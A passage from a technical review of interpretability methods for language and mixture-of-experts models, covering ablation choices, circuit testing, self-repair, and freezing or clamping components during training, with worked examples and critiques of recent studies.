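where g is the gate of its expert, m is how strongly the neuron responds to its input, and v is the vector it writes. Only v belongs entirely to the neuron. Its response m depends on its input weights and also on what earlier layers deliver, and g comes from the router. Suppose that a neuron in expert 5 doubles its output on digits between two checkpoints. If g went from 0.2 to 0.4 while m and v stayed the same, the neuron gained through the router. If g stayed at 0.2 and m doubled, one can run the old input weights on the new inputs to see whether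 the neuron or the earlier layers changed. Logging the three factors at each checkpoint costs little more than logging the score.

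## Removing components after training

Ablation measures a component's influence by running the model without it, which gives more direct evidence than the estimates calculated by attribution. However, the later layers still need an input in place of the component's output, so the researcher has to choose a replacement. No replacement is neutral, and the choice can change the conclusion about the component.

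### What to put in the component's place

Three replacements for a component's output are common. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, often one that differs only in a key word.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, explain the difference between the first two by writing an attention head's output as an average plus a deviation that depends on the input:

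$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). If a head writes almost the same vector on every input and later layers have come to rely on that constant, zeroing the head may badly damage the model's performance, while mean ablation will have almost no effect. Both results are correct, because the model needs the constant but the head carries no information about the task.

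Zeroing can even strengthen the signal that the researcher meant to remove. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the replacements on one scale. They use pairs of statements that are identical except that one is true and the other false. If a neuron has activation a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner, then replacing it with the value v gives a dose of

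$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

At a dose of λ = 1 the neuron keeps its original value, at 0 it has the same value on both statements, and at −1 it has the value from the other statement in the pair. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Replacing it with the average, 2, gives a dose of 0 on both. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which moves the neuron well past its value on the false one. On the false statement the dose is +2, which doubles the evidence that the statement is false. Zeroing this neuron could therefore make the model worse on true statements and better on false ones, and averaging the results over both could hide the neuron's role completely.

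No type of ablation is consistently the strictest. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) scored how well a known circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour, and resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. By contrast, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were easier to get by patching in activations from other inputs, though mean ablation led to much more complete circuits. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), zero and mean ablation gave similar results for operations on two strings but not for operations on one. Running at least two kinds of ablation and reporting all the results is a sensible precaution.

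### Taking an expert out of a router's choice

Removing an expert requires a further decision, because the gates of the selected experts add up to one. Suppose a layer uses two experts per token, and the router gives experts 5, 2 and 7 relative weights of 6, 4 and 2. There are three ways to remove expert 5.

| Method | Output of the layer |
|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.6 E₅ + 0.4 E₂ |
| Set expert 5's output to zero | 0.4 E₂ |
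| Set it to zero and rescale the gates | E₂ |
| Mask expert 5 before the router selects | 0.67 E₂ + 0.33 E₇ |

Zeroing alone also makes the layer's output smaller, which can hurt performance for reasons unrelated to what expert 5 computes. Rescaling avoids much of this but gives expert 2 more weight than the router assigned. Masking makes the router select expert 7 instead, so the measured drop in performance depends on how well expert 7 handles the token. If expert 7 can do the same work, expert 5 will look unimportant.

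Zeroing an expert is closer to measuring what it adds on a given token, while masking it is closer to measuring whether the model can work without it. In their audit, Engmann and colleagues zeroed one expert at one position, so their figures aren't comparable with figures from studies that mask experts throughout the text.

### Proposing and testing a circuit

A circuit's boundary, unlike an expert's, is a hypothesis. The most direct way to propose a circuit is to replace each component's output in turn with its output on an altered input, and keep the components whose replacement changes the result most. This requires a separate run of the model for each component, so a common shortcut, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), estimates all the effects together. It multiplies the change in each component's output by the slope of the result with respect to that output,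 averaged over several points between the altered input and the original. The highest-scoring components or connections become the proposed circuit.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use statistical tests to check whether a circuit accounts for a model's behaviour. To test sufficiency, they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. To test necessity, they ablate the circuit and measure how much the behaviour degrades. To test minimality, they remove single connections from the circuit to find any that make no difference.

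The first two tests compare the proposed circuit with 100 random ones. The circuit must do better than at least 96 of them to support the claim, at the 5 per cent significance level, that it beats at least 90 per cent of random circuits. This comparison is essential because removing any large part of a network usually does some harm.

Researchers tested four circuits that others had found in trained transformers. All four matched the model more closely than random circuits of the same size, and ablating any of them did more harm than ablating a random circuit from the rest of the model. But two of the four failed the minimality test because they contained unnecessary connections. Removing about half of the connections from a circuit for choosing a later year, and about 20 per cent from a circuit for choosing the right name, had little effect on how well they matched the model.

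In the necessity test on these two circuits, Shi and colleagues also found that knocking out the whole model did less harm than knocking out the circuit alone. This strange result appeared when they used replacement values from altered inputs, but not with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit, especially when the replacement values come from altered inputs.

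A circuit can also pass all these tests without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built circuits for six tasks, including addition and two sets of science questions, in five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task they took the top 10 per cent of components by attribution score. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the examples. They then measured

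$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}$$

where the random set has the same number of components of each type as the circuit.

Circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks did well on this measure for most tasks. However, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With relevance patching, a second attribution method, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits shared most of their feed-forward blocks. Testing only the addition circuit on addition would have shown a strong effect, but not that ablating the circuit for science questions affected addition to a similar degree.

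Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, whereas the larger units were too general to pick out a task. But the neurons varied too much from one example to the next to describe the task. Those that recurred in at least half of the examples covered only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit.

The attribution method affected the circuit more than the task did. Li and Subramani found that the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of all the components in either circuit, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. If someone reports that training enlarged "the arithmetic circuit", it is therefore worth checking whether a second method finds the same circuit.

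### Six expert families in Command A+

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, June 2026) tested specificity in Command A+, an open model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters. Each of the model's mixture-of-experts layers uses 8 of 128 experts per token, plus one shared expert that always runs.

The researchers first recorded which experts the router used on different kinds of text. They used these records to choose six families of 16 experts each, for mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. Each family held the experts with the highest "lift", meaning those the router used unusually often on that kind of text. They fixed the families and their expected roles before removing anything, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

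They then masked each family in every layer and let the router choose other experts. For a family to count as a module, the damage to its own subject had to exceed the average damage from removing 16 random experts by more than two standard deviations. The damage to any other subject of the same kind also had to be at most a third of the damage to the family's own subject.

The table shows the main results as increases in loss, in nats. The language results come from Wikipedia articles not used to choose the families. The "random band" is the average for random experts plus two standard deviations.

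| Family | Own subject | Random band | Worst effect elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 0.24 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 0.33 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 0.22 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 0.35 |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | not given |

Arabic clearly passed. Its loss rose by 1.80 nats per token, which means the model gave the right token about a sixth of its former probability. Spanish and mathematics also passed, Spanish by only 0.002 nats, and code failed by 0.009. Salomone and colleagues then applied a stricter rule that uses the unfavourable end of each 95 per cent confidence interval, and only Arabic passed.

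The researchers scored the same ablations with four metrics: accuracy on tasks, the likelihood of the problem text, the likelihood of the correct solution, and the likelihood of text in each language. Removing the Spanish experts seemed to affect Spanish selectively on a set of translated passages, but on Wikipedia it also substantially damaged Arabic. The Spanish and Arabic groups shared only two experts, and the researchers could not tell whether those two caused the damage to Arabic.

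Mathematics looked selective when measured by the likelihood of the correct solution, but not when measured by accuracy. Removing the family lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on a mathematics test and by 11 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, far above the one-third limit. Salomone and colleagues suggest that the two subjects share some reasoning, which matters when the model has to solve a problem but not when it only has to assign a probability to a given answer.

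Removing the code family did not change accuracy on programming tasks, but it raised the loss by 1.29 nats on the text of programming problems and by 0.62 nats on mathematical text. The code experts therefore affect how the model reads code, but the test does not show whether the model needs them to write code.

The accuracy tests used only 25 mathematics problems, 60 programming tasks and 80 general questions, each run once, so the 16-point fall in mathematics is a difference of four problems. Failing the stricter rule is also weak evidence that a family is not a module, because a family can fail just by having a wide confidence interval. The mathematics family failed because its effects were small compared with their uncertainty, even though its ratio of 0.22 was slightly better than Arabic's.

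The random comparison has weaknesses too. Salomone and colleagues matched the random sets by number of experts but not by usage, and estimated the band from only about ten draws. The Arabic family consists of experts that the router often picks for Arabic, so removing it disrupts more Arabic tokens than removing 16 experts at random. Some of the gap between 1.80 and 0.64 may reflect this difference in usage. A fairer comparison would remove other experts that are just as active on Arabic.

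The way they formed the families may also have hidden some modules. They identify the two experts that Arabic and Spanish share only by number, as 30 and 86, and they mask each family in every layer, so a family seems to be a single list of 16 expert numbers. But expert 30 in one layer is unrelated to expert 30 in the next. If Spanish relies on differently numbered experts in each layer, this test would miss many of them and remove others that have little to do with Spanish.

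As a positive control, the researchers ran their pipeline on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in which earlier work had found separate experts for languages and tasks. The top experts for different languages overlapped by 0.60, compared with 0.19 between languages and tasks. In Command A+ the figures were 0.49 and 0.40. The Qwen3 result shows that their routing records can reveal separate families, but they don't report the damage from removing experts in Qwen3, so it doesn't show that the ablation test can confirm those families. They also didn't run a negative control on a model known to have no modules.

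The main tests used a version of Command A+ with weights compressed to four bits. A repeat on the uncompressed model gave 1.81 nats for Arabic and the same overall verdict, so compression does not explain the failures. Spanish went from narrowly passing the looser rule to narrowly failing it.

### Attention heads that appear after post-training

Park and colleagues used circuits to look for attention heads that further training had brought into use. They used EAP-IG to build circuits for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, and for several models derived from it. They called a head "emergent" if it was in the later model's circuit but not in the original's. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, they found 32 emergent heads in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate the larger model's answers), 34 after their own supervised fine-tuning, and 19 or 20 after GRPO,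 depending on the training data.

An emergent head is not necessarily new. All these models have the same number of heads, and a small increase in the scores of a head's connections can lift them above the cutoff for entering the circuit. Park and colleagues also changed the text between models. For the original model, the main input contained the opening of an answer in that model's own style, and the altered input contained the opening of a reasoning model's answer. They swapped these openings for the later models. Some heads may therefore have appeared because the text changed, even if training did not change what they do.

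To find out whether the heads mattered, they zeroed five to ten of them at a time in two distilled models. For comparison, they also zeroed heads found only in the original model's circuit and heads from a circuit for general-knowledge questions. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model and heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) | AMC (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
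| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, original model's | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B, general-knowledge | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, original model's | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B, general-knowledge | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Removing the emergent heads lowered all of the smaller model's scores, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that these heads support its reasoning. But removing the original model's heads did more harm on two of the four tests. In the larger model, removing the emergent heads raised three of the four scores. The AIME benchmark has 30 problems, so the smaller model's fall from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem. All three ablations raised the larger model's score on the same benchmark by three or four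 problems, which suggests that differences of this size may be noise. Park and colleagues also did not test the effect of removing random heads.

Removing the heads that emerged in supervised fine-tuning appears to have a much stronger effect. Scores of 13.3, 38.5 and 56.0 on three mathematics tests fell to 0.1 or less. However, the scores before removal are identical to those of the original model. If Park and colleagues removed the heads from that model, it already depended on them before the training that supposedly brought them into use. If they removed them from a fine-tuned model, the table lacks the right baseline.

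They also changed the strength of the GRPO heads in the original model. Halving it lowered the 2024 AIME score from 13.3 to 3.3 and raised the score on another test, MATH, from 56.0 to 63.0. Increasing it by 30 per cent also lowered the AIME score to 3.3 and raised the MATH score, to 60.2. Because weakening and strengthening the heads moved each score in the same direction, it is hard to say what the heads contribute.

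Park and colleagues built a circuit every 100 training steps, and this comparison over time is more informative. In supervised fine-tuning, about half of the emergent heads had appeared by step 100, and most stayed until the end. In GRPO, heads entered and left the circuit throughout, and the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward. The final GRPO set was smaller and overlapped little with the middle and later layers, where the supervised heads were concentrated.

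The type of training may not have caused this difference. The learning rate for supervised fine-tuning was 40 times that of the main GRPO run, so each update could move the weights much further. Heads near the cutoff would also appear and disappear after small changes. The pattern was less clear in a Llama model with a billion parameters, where GRPO added many more heads after step 500 even though its learning rate was lower still. Park and colleagues suggest that a weaker starting model needs broader changes.

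### Redundancy and self-repair

A small effect from removing a component can mean that the component does little, or that something else compensates for its loss. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name, "Mary", to the output. The correct name's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, is 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three heads changes this gap by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the three heads together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

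Testing components one at a time cannot reliably find such backups. While the main heads work, a completely idle backup looks just like an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate u twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main set S:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, } S \text{ already gone}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, } S \text{ present})$$

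Here 𝓔 is the size of the change in the model's output. A backup gets a high score because it matters much more once S is removed. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the known backups no longer stood out. The method requires the main heads to be identified first, and it finds backups for those heads only.

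Compensation can also come from a part that normally opposes the removed ones. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied a head that lowers the score of a word when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. This usually helps by stopping the model from repeating words too confidently. In the name task, however, the head lowers the score of the right name, which the name movers raise. When the name movers are removed, the head has nothing to suppress, so it stops lowering that score and the right name regains some of its lead. This head and one other like it accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair in that task.

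Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair works this way. In a task where models judged statements true or false, they gradually changed the strength of the most important neurons and measured how 81 later units responded. For 68 of them the response was close to a straight line, whereas a unit that switched on only after a failure would have stayed flat and then jumped. Of the 68, 52 were "counterweights", which had opposed the main neurons all along, and the other 16 reinforced them.

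This is good evidence that counterweights exist, but not that they explain all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights were tied to words for truth and falsehood, so the sample doesn't show how common counterweights are elsewhere. In the name task, McDougall and colleagues also found backup heads that used a different mechanism from the suppressing heads.

The distinction matters when deciding what training reinforced. A counterweight affects the intact model's output, so training can favour it for that effect, and self-repair may be a by-product. It is harder to see how training could favour an idle part as a backup because, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, this kind of damage never occurs in ordinary use. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, which switches off parts at random during training and would otherwise be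 an obvious explanation for self-repair.

Self-repair is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for each attention head in a billion-parameter model, across a million tokens. For many heads in later layers, other components partly compensated for the head's removal, but removing it still had a small, noticeable effect.

Redundancy can also make an increase in a component's importance look like a decrease when researchers compare checkpoints. Suppose that before training, removing expert 5 raises the loss on arithmetic by 0.10 nats, removing expert 2 raises it by 0.02, and removing both raises it by 0.12. After training, the figures are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.30. The model now relies on the pair much more than before, but expert 5 looks less important when removed alone because either expert can compensate for the other.

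### When removal exaggerates a component's role

Entanglement has the opposite effect from redundancy. If many abilities depend on one component, removing it will damage whichever ability the researcher tests. For example, removing the general-knowledge circuit's heads from the smaller distilled model reduced its scores on competition mathematics to zero, but this does not show that those heads are specific to mathematics. Removing the heads from supervised fine-tuning did similar damage on all three mathematics tests, and a test on unrelated text would have shown whether those heads were any more specific.

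The random-component comparison does not solve this problem, because removing a part that every task needs will also do more damage than removing a random part. The Command A+ study therefore had a separate condition for damage to other subjects. Whether a part meets that condition depends on which other subjects the researchers include. Arabic passed when they compared it with a few other languages, but they might have found more damage in a language closer to Arabic, such as Persian or Urdu.

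Removing a component can also improve a score if that component was interfering with others. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) warns that a set of heads may appear sufficient under zero ablation partly because zeroing all the other heads removes such interference.

### Repeating the removal at earlier checkpoints

Ablating a component of the finished model shows whether the model depends on it now, but that dependence may predate the training in question. To find out when it arose, researchers need to repeat the ablation at earlier checkpoints with the same inputs and the same type of replacement. For mean ablation, they should recalculate the component's average output at each checkpoint, because later layers adapt to its current output.

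The random comparison needs repeating after training too, because training can make the whole model more sensitive to losing any expert. Suppose that removing expert 5 raises the loss on arithmetic by 0.05 nats before training and 0.20 after it, while removing an equally active random expert raises it by 0.04 before and 0.12 after. The effect of removing expert 5 grew by 0.15 nats, but the effect of removing the random expert also grew by 0.08, so only 0.07 of the increase is specific to expert 5.

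This method works only if the model can already do the task to some extent, because removing a circuit cannot take away an ability the model does not yet have. Li and Subramani tried to track how important circuits were during the training of a billion-parameter model, but its accuracy was close to chance for most of the run. The loss on correct answers may still show gradual progress at that stage, so it is a better measure than accuracy.

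A clear rise in a component's importance at a known step doesn't show what caused it. Park and colleagues say that GRPO tries out heads and discards those that fail to improve the reward. Their evidence is that the number of new heads rose and fell with the reward. But GRPO has no step that tests a head, and one large update could have changed both the circuit and the reward. Similarly, if expert 5 becomes essential at step 5,000, the router may have sent it more digits because its answers were better or because of a balancing rule. Ablation at every checkpoint could give the same results in either case.

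## Freezing, clamping and transplanting components during training

Ablating a component of a finished model can't show whether training had to change that component to improve the model, because the other parts have already adapted to it. For example, expert 5 may become essential for arithmetic during training even though expert 2 would have learned arithmetic if expert 5 had stayed fixed. To find out, researchers have to repeat the training with expert 5 held fixed.

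Let G be the gain that a training run produces on a fixed test. Two runs with altered training give two different measures of a component c:

$$\text{needed}(c) = G(\text{all parts train}) - G(\text{all but } c \text{ train}), \qquad \text{enough}(c) = G(\text{only } c \text{ trains})$$

Suppose normal training raises arithmetic accuracy by 10 points, training with expert 5 frozen raises it by 9, and training only expert 5 raises it by 7. The change in expert 5 was then enough for most of the gain but necessary for only one point of it. A component's change can also be necessary but not enough. In the chain of two weights a and b, if both start near zero, training either one alone barely reduces the loss, while training both removes it.

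Researchers can freeze one part, train one part alone, hold a computation at its ideal value (clamping), or move weights from a later checkpoint into an earlier one (transplanting). Experiments that freeze one part or train it alone need two comparison runs. One is an unaltered run with the same starting weights and data order. The other gives the same treatment to a different component of similar size and usage. Without the second, a small drop in performance from freezing expert 5 may only mean that the model had fewer weights to train. Repeating every run with several random seeds shows how much unaltered runs differ from each other.

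Blocking an expert's gradient doesn't always freeze its weights, because the optimiser may keep shrinking them or applying leftover momentum, so it is worth checking that the weights are the same before and after training. The router can also still give a frozen expert more influence. Freezing expert 5 therefore tests only whether its weights had to change, which is a narrower question than whether training reinforced it.

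### Training only the last router

Routers and experts are normally trained together, so the finished model doesn't show which of them produced a gain. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) froze every expert in two open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, and trained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001 per cent of the weights.

There was reason to suspect the router, because neither the task loss nor a balancing rule gives it any signal about whether a different set of experts would have predicted the same token better.

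To see what training had missed, the researchers took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and compared the set of experts the router usually chose at each token with 32 alternative sets with the same number of experts. They generated the alternatives by adding random noise to the scores of the router's 32 highest-ranked experts. For each set, they left the rest of the model unchanged and recorded the probability it gave to the next token in the solution. In Qwen's last layer, the choice of experts hardly mattered for most tokens. The researchers called about 7 per cent of tokens fragile because the alternatives gave the next token an average probability of 50 per cent or less. For these tokens, the usual set gave the next token an average probability of 40.2 per cent, and the best of the 33 sets gave it 60.6 per cent.

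Part of that gap comes from picking the best of 33 with hindsight. The token in the solution may also have been a lucky draw, as Yoon and colleagues acknowledge. The usual choice looks more like a safe, middling one than a consistently bad one. It was the best on only 0.8 per cent of fragile tokens, compared with 3 per cent for a random pick, but it was among the ten best on 36.7 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a random pick.

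The update to the router used a similar search. Whenever the model gave the next token a probability below about 0.90, the training code sampled alternative sets of experts and found the one with the lowest loss. If that set beat the current one, the code trained the router to prefer it, with more weight when the difference in loss was larger. Experts in both sets canceled out of this objective, so the update raised the scores of experts only in the better set and lowered the scores of those only in the current one. After training, the router chose experts as usual, without a search.

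Yoon and colleagues trained on about 2,000 correct solutions, then tested the models on competition problems with 160 attempts at each. They measured the chance that at least one of K attempts is right. The updated models did slightly better for most values of K, and the confidence bands did not overlap over part of the range. Yoon and colleagues present this as a check that such gains exist and do not recommend the update as a way to improve models.

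They also looked at what the update had changed. The table gives percentages for the old router on text written with it, the new router on that same text, and the new router on text written with the new router.

| | Old router, old text | New router, old text | New router, new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that are fragile | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Usual choice is the best of 33 (fragile tokens) | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
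| Probability of the next token (fragile) | 37.5 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Probability of the next token (ambiguous) | 77.2 | 77.7 | 77.9 |
| Probability of the next token (confident) | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 |

The router's choices now rank higher among the alternatives, but predictions on the same text barely improved. Some tokens moved between groups, so the fall from 37.5 to 35.0 doesn't show that fragile tokens got worse. Weighting the three groups by size gives an overall average of about 89.6 per cent with the old router and 89.8 with the new one, a difference close to rounding error. The average for the new text is 91.1 per cent, but that text may be easier to predict. It is therefore unclear how the update produced the small gain on competition problems.

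The experts were frozen, so the gain must have come from using them differently. A change in the router can therefore be enough for a small improvement. This result doesn't show how much routers contribute in ordinary training, which doesn't compare one set of experts with another. To compare the router's contribution with the experts', one would also train only the last layer's experts on the same 2,000 solutions. Training the router on those solutions with the ordinary loss would separate the benefit of comparing routes from the benefit of extra practice in mathematics.

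### Frozen experts with a trained router

Other researchers have trained routers over experts that were already specialised. Suzuki and Okumura (2026), in *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, built a controller for agents that have to cross a grid without colliding. Each of its four experts was trained on one kind of map: mazes, warehouses, rooms or random obstacles. Every expert scores the possible moves, and a router blends the scores.

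They trained the combined system first on a teacher's moves and then, in some versions, on reward. The table shows the percentage-point rise in success rate over the original pretrained network, averaged over six kinds of map.

| Trained on the teacher's moves | No reward training | Reward trains the router | Reward trains router and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router only | 10.4 | 10.9 | 13.4 |
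| Router and experts | 2.8 | 2.7 | 6.5 |

Updating the experts during the first stage did a lot of harm, mostly on one unfamiliar map. Success there rose by 13.3 points with frozen experts and fell by 18.3 with updated ones. On the other five kinds of map, it rose by an average of 9.8 points with frozen experts and 7.0 with updated ones. In the reward stage, however, updating the experts helped in both rows. The value of changing the experts depends on what they are learning from, so a freezing test under one kind of training is weak evidence about another.

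The router accounts for only part of the 10.4 points, because the comparison starts from a network that had not yet specialised. Suzuki and Okumura also blended the same four experts with equal weights and no router. Across all test instances, the pretrained network solved 81.4 per cent, the equal blend 90.3 per cent and the learned router 91.6 per cent. The learned router therefore accounted for 1.3 points of the 10.2-point rise. A single network of similar size, trained on the same kinds of map, did better than all three, at 94.9 per cent.

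In *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) used reward to train five expert adapters for language models, one each for mathematics, commonsense questions, medicine, reading comprehension and grammar. They then froze the adapters and trained a router to choose one for each token. They conclude that combining the adapters mainly requires learning which one to select.

But their main method also trains a small adapter in the attention layers, so it doesn't test the router alone. Without that adapter, the average score fell from 72.1 to 67.5 in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 79.8 to 78.7 in the 8-billion-parameter model. More than four points of the smaller model's score therefore came from weights outside the router. Rival systems that kept training the adapters scored lower than the full method, but they also scaled down or blended the adapters' outputs,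 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing.

As a simpler baseline, Molavi and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the subject of a prompt and applied the matching adapter to the whole prompt. This scored 72.8 in the smaller model and 79.9 in the larger, about the same as the separate adapters on their own subjects. Picking the right adapter is therefore enough when each prompt has one subject. The smaller model's router on its own scored about five points lower than this baseline.

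### Clamping the steps of an induction head

A frozen component stays in its starting state, which may be useless. Clamping instead holds a computation at its ideal value from the first training step, so researchers can see how quickly the rest of the system learns when that computation is already correct.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used clamping to study a circuit that continues repeated patterns. They trained small transformers on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images of handwritten characters and the digits for labels. The right answer here is 0, the label that followed A before. The labels are random in every sequence, so the network has to read the answer from the sequence and can't memorise it. The circuit does this in five steps:

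1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it.
2. It copies that earlier token's content forward, so the position of "0" now also carries the information that A came before it.
3. A head in the second layer, the induction head, reads the right parts of the information at each position.
4. It matches the final A with the position that carries "A came before".
5. It copies the label at that position to the output.

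Early in ordinary training the network learns to choose between the two labels in the sequence, and its accuracy then stays at 50 per cent for a long time before the loss suddenly drops. Singh and colleagues explain the delay with a toy model in which the output is a product of three learned quantities. With single numbers in place of their vectors, the loss and one of its slopes are

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -(1 - abc)\,bc$$

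If all three numbers are 0.1, the slope for a is about −0.01, and each number changes slowly because the other two are small. If we hold b and c at 1, the slope becomes −0.9, so a starts changing 90 times as fast, and the loss falls smoothly, with no plateau.

Researchers can look for the parts of a real circuit by clamping some of its steps and checking whether the loss still has a plateau. If it does, the remaining steps probably contain at least two parts that depend on each other to be learned. Singh and colleagues clamped different steps with only one second-layer head switched on.

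| Steps clamped | What still had to be learned | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Step 1 | Steps 2 to 5 | Much the same shape |
| Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 3 to 5 | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| Everything needed for matching | Copying the label | Smooth |
| Everything needed for copying | Matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
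| Steps 1 and 2, and copying | Matching in the second layer | Close to smooth |

They conclude that the first-layer head, the matching in the second layer and the copying of the label are learned together and delay one another. Researchers had generally concentrated on the first two because they assumed that copying was easy.

The data determined which of these parts set the timing. Adding more kinds of character delayed the drop in the full network. When the other two parts were clamped, matching took longer to learn, but copying was no harder. Adding more labels also delayed the drop, but in that case copying was slow to learn and matching was unaffected. With only the first layer clamped, both changes to the data caused a delay, so the two causes could not be told apart.

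Ablating or correcting components at saved checkpoints doesn't show how copying would have developed if matching had worked from the start of training. Singh and colleagues also took checkpoints from an ordinary run, gave each one a perfect matching pattern, and measured the loss. Copying still seemed to emerge suddenly. In an ordinary run, the copying weights get little useful gradient until matching works, so their progress depends on the other parts. Clamping the correct matching pattern throughout training removes that dependence.

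Clamps have side effects. Singh and colleagues initially fixed the first layer's weights at their values from a fully trained network. The second layer learned much faster when those weights came from a network with the same random start than when they came from one with a different start, although both sets of weights performed the first two steps well. Each network stores information in directions that depend on its starting weights, and the second layer has to learn to read them. The researchers therefore clamped activations instead. Their clamp on steps 1 and 2 still made the task somewhat easier, because it separated information that normally overlaps. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token slowed learning severely, probably because some of those heads help with copying.

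This early work used very small networks, with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, that trained in about seven minutes on a laptop. Larger models may divide the work differently among their parts. Singh and colleagues argue that clamping could still be computationally feasible in larger models, because each part learned much faster on its own than in the full circuit.

### Which representations survive

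Sometimes several parts could do the same job, but only a few remain after training. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied this in small networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime p. Such networks arrange the numbers around circles. In a circle of frequency k, the number t is at the angle 2πkt/p, so different frequencies put the numbers in different orders. With p = 59, there are 29 possible circles. The random starting weights contain a faint trace of each, but usually only three to five remain after training.

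For each frequency, they measured the strength of its trace in the embedding, the table of vectors that represents the numbers:

$$\text{signal}_k = \Big\|\sum_{n=0}^{p-1} e^{-2\pi i k n / p}\,\mathbf{E}_n\Big\|^2$$

where **E**_n is the vector for the number n. They then kept the starting embedding fixed across 50 runs, varied the rest of the network's starting weights and the training data, and counted how often each frequency survived. They did this for ten embeddings. The correlation between a frequency's starting signal and its survival rate was 0.85. Frequencies whose signals grew faster, or shrank less, in the first four steps were also more likely to survive.

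A classifier that used both properties identified the surviving frequencies with 83.8 per cent accuracy. This accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how many frequencies survive. If three to five of 29 do, guessing that every frequency dies would be right 83 to 90 per cent of the time.

The intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation. Ding and colleagues raised or lowered one frequency's starting signal and then trained the network. The frequency nearly always survived when its starting signal was much larger than the others' and rarely survived when it was much smaller, so a head start does affect the outcome. In another test, they made two frequencies strong and reduced all the others almost to zero. The strongest always survived, but the network sometimes revived a near-zero frequency instead of the second strongest.

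Ding and colleagues also froze the embedding at its starting values and trained only the rest of the network. The network did far better when the embedding had more dimensions than there were numbers to represent. A large enough random embedding already contains usable circles, so the embedding doesn't have to change for the network to learn the task.

This case shows unusually clearly what training favours. The circles are mathematically equivalent and equally suited to addition. Circles as a type survive because they help the network add. But frequency 7 may survive while frequency 12 disappears only because frequency 7 started with a larger signal, so its survival is not evidence that it was more useful.

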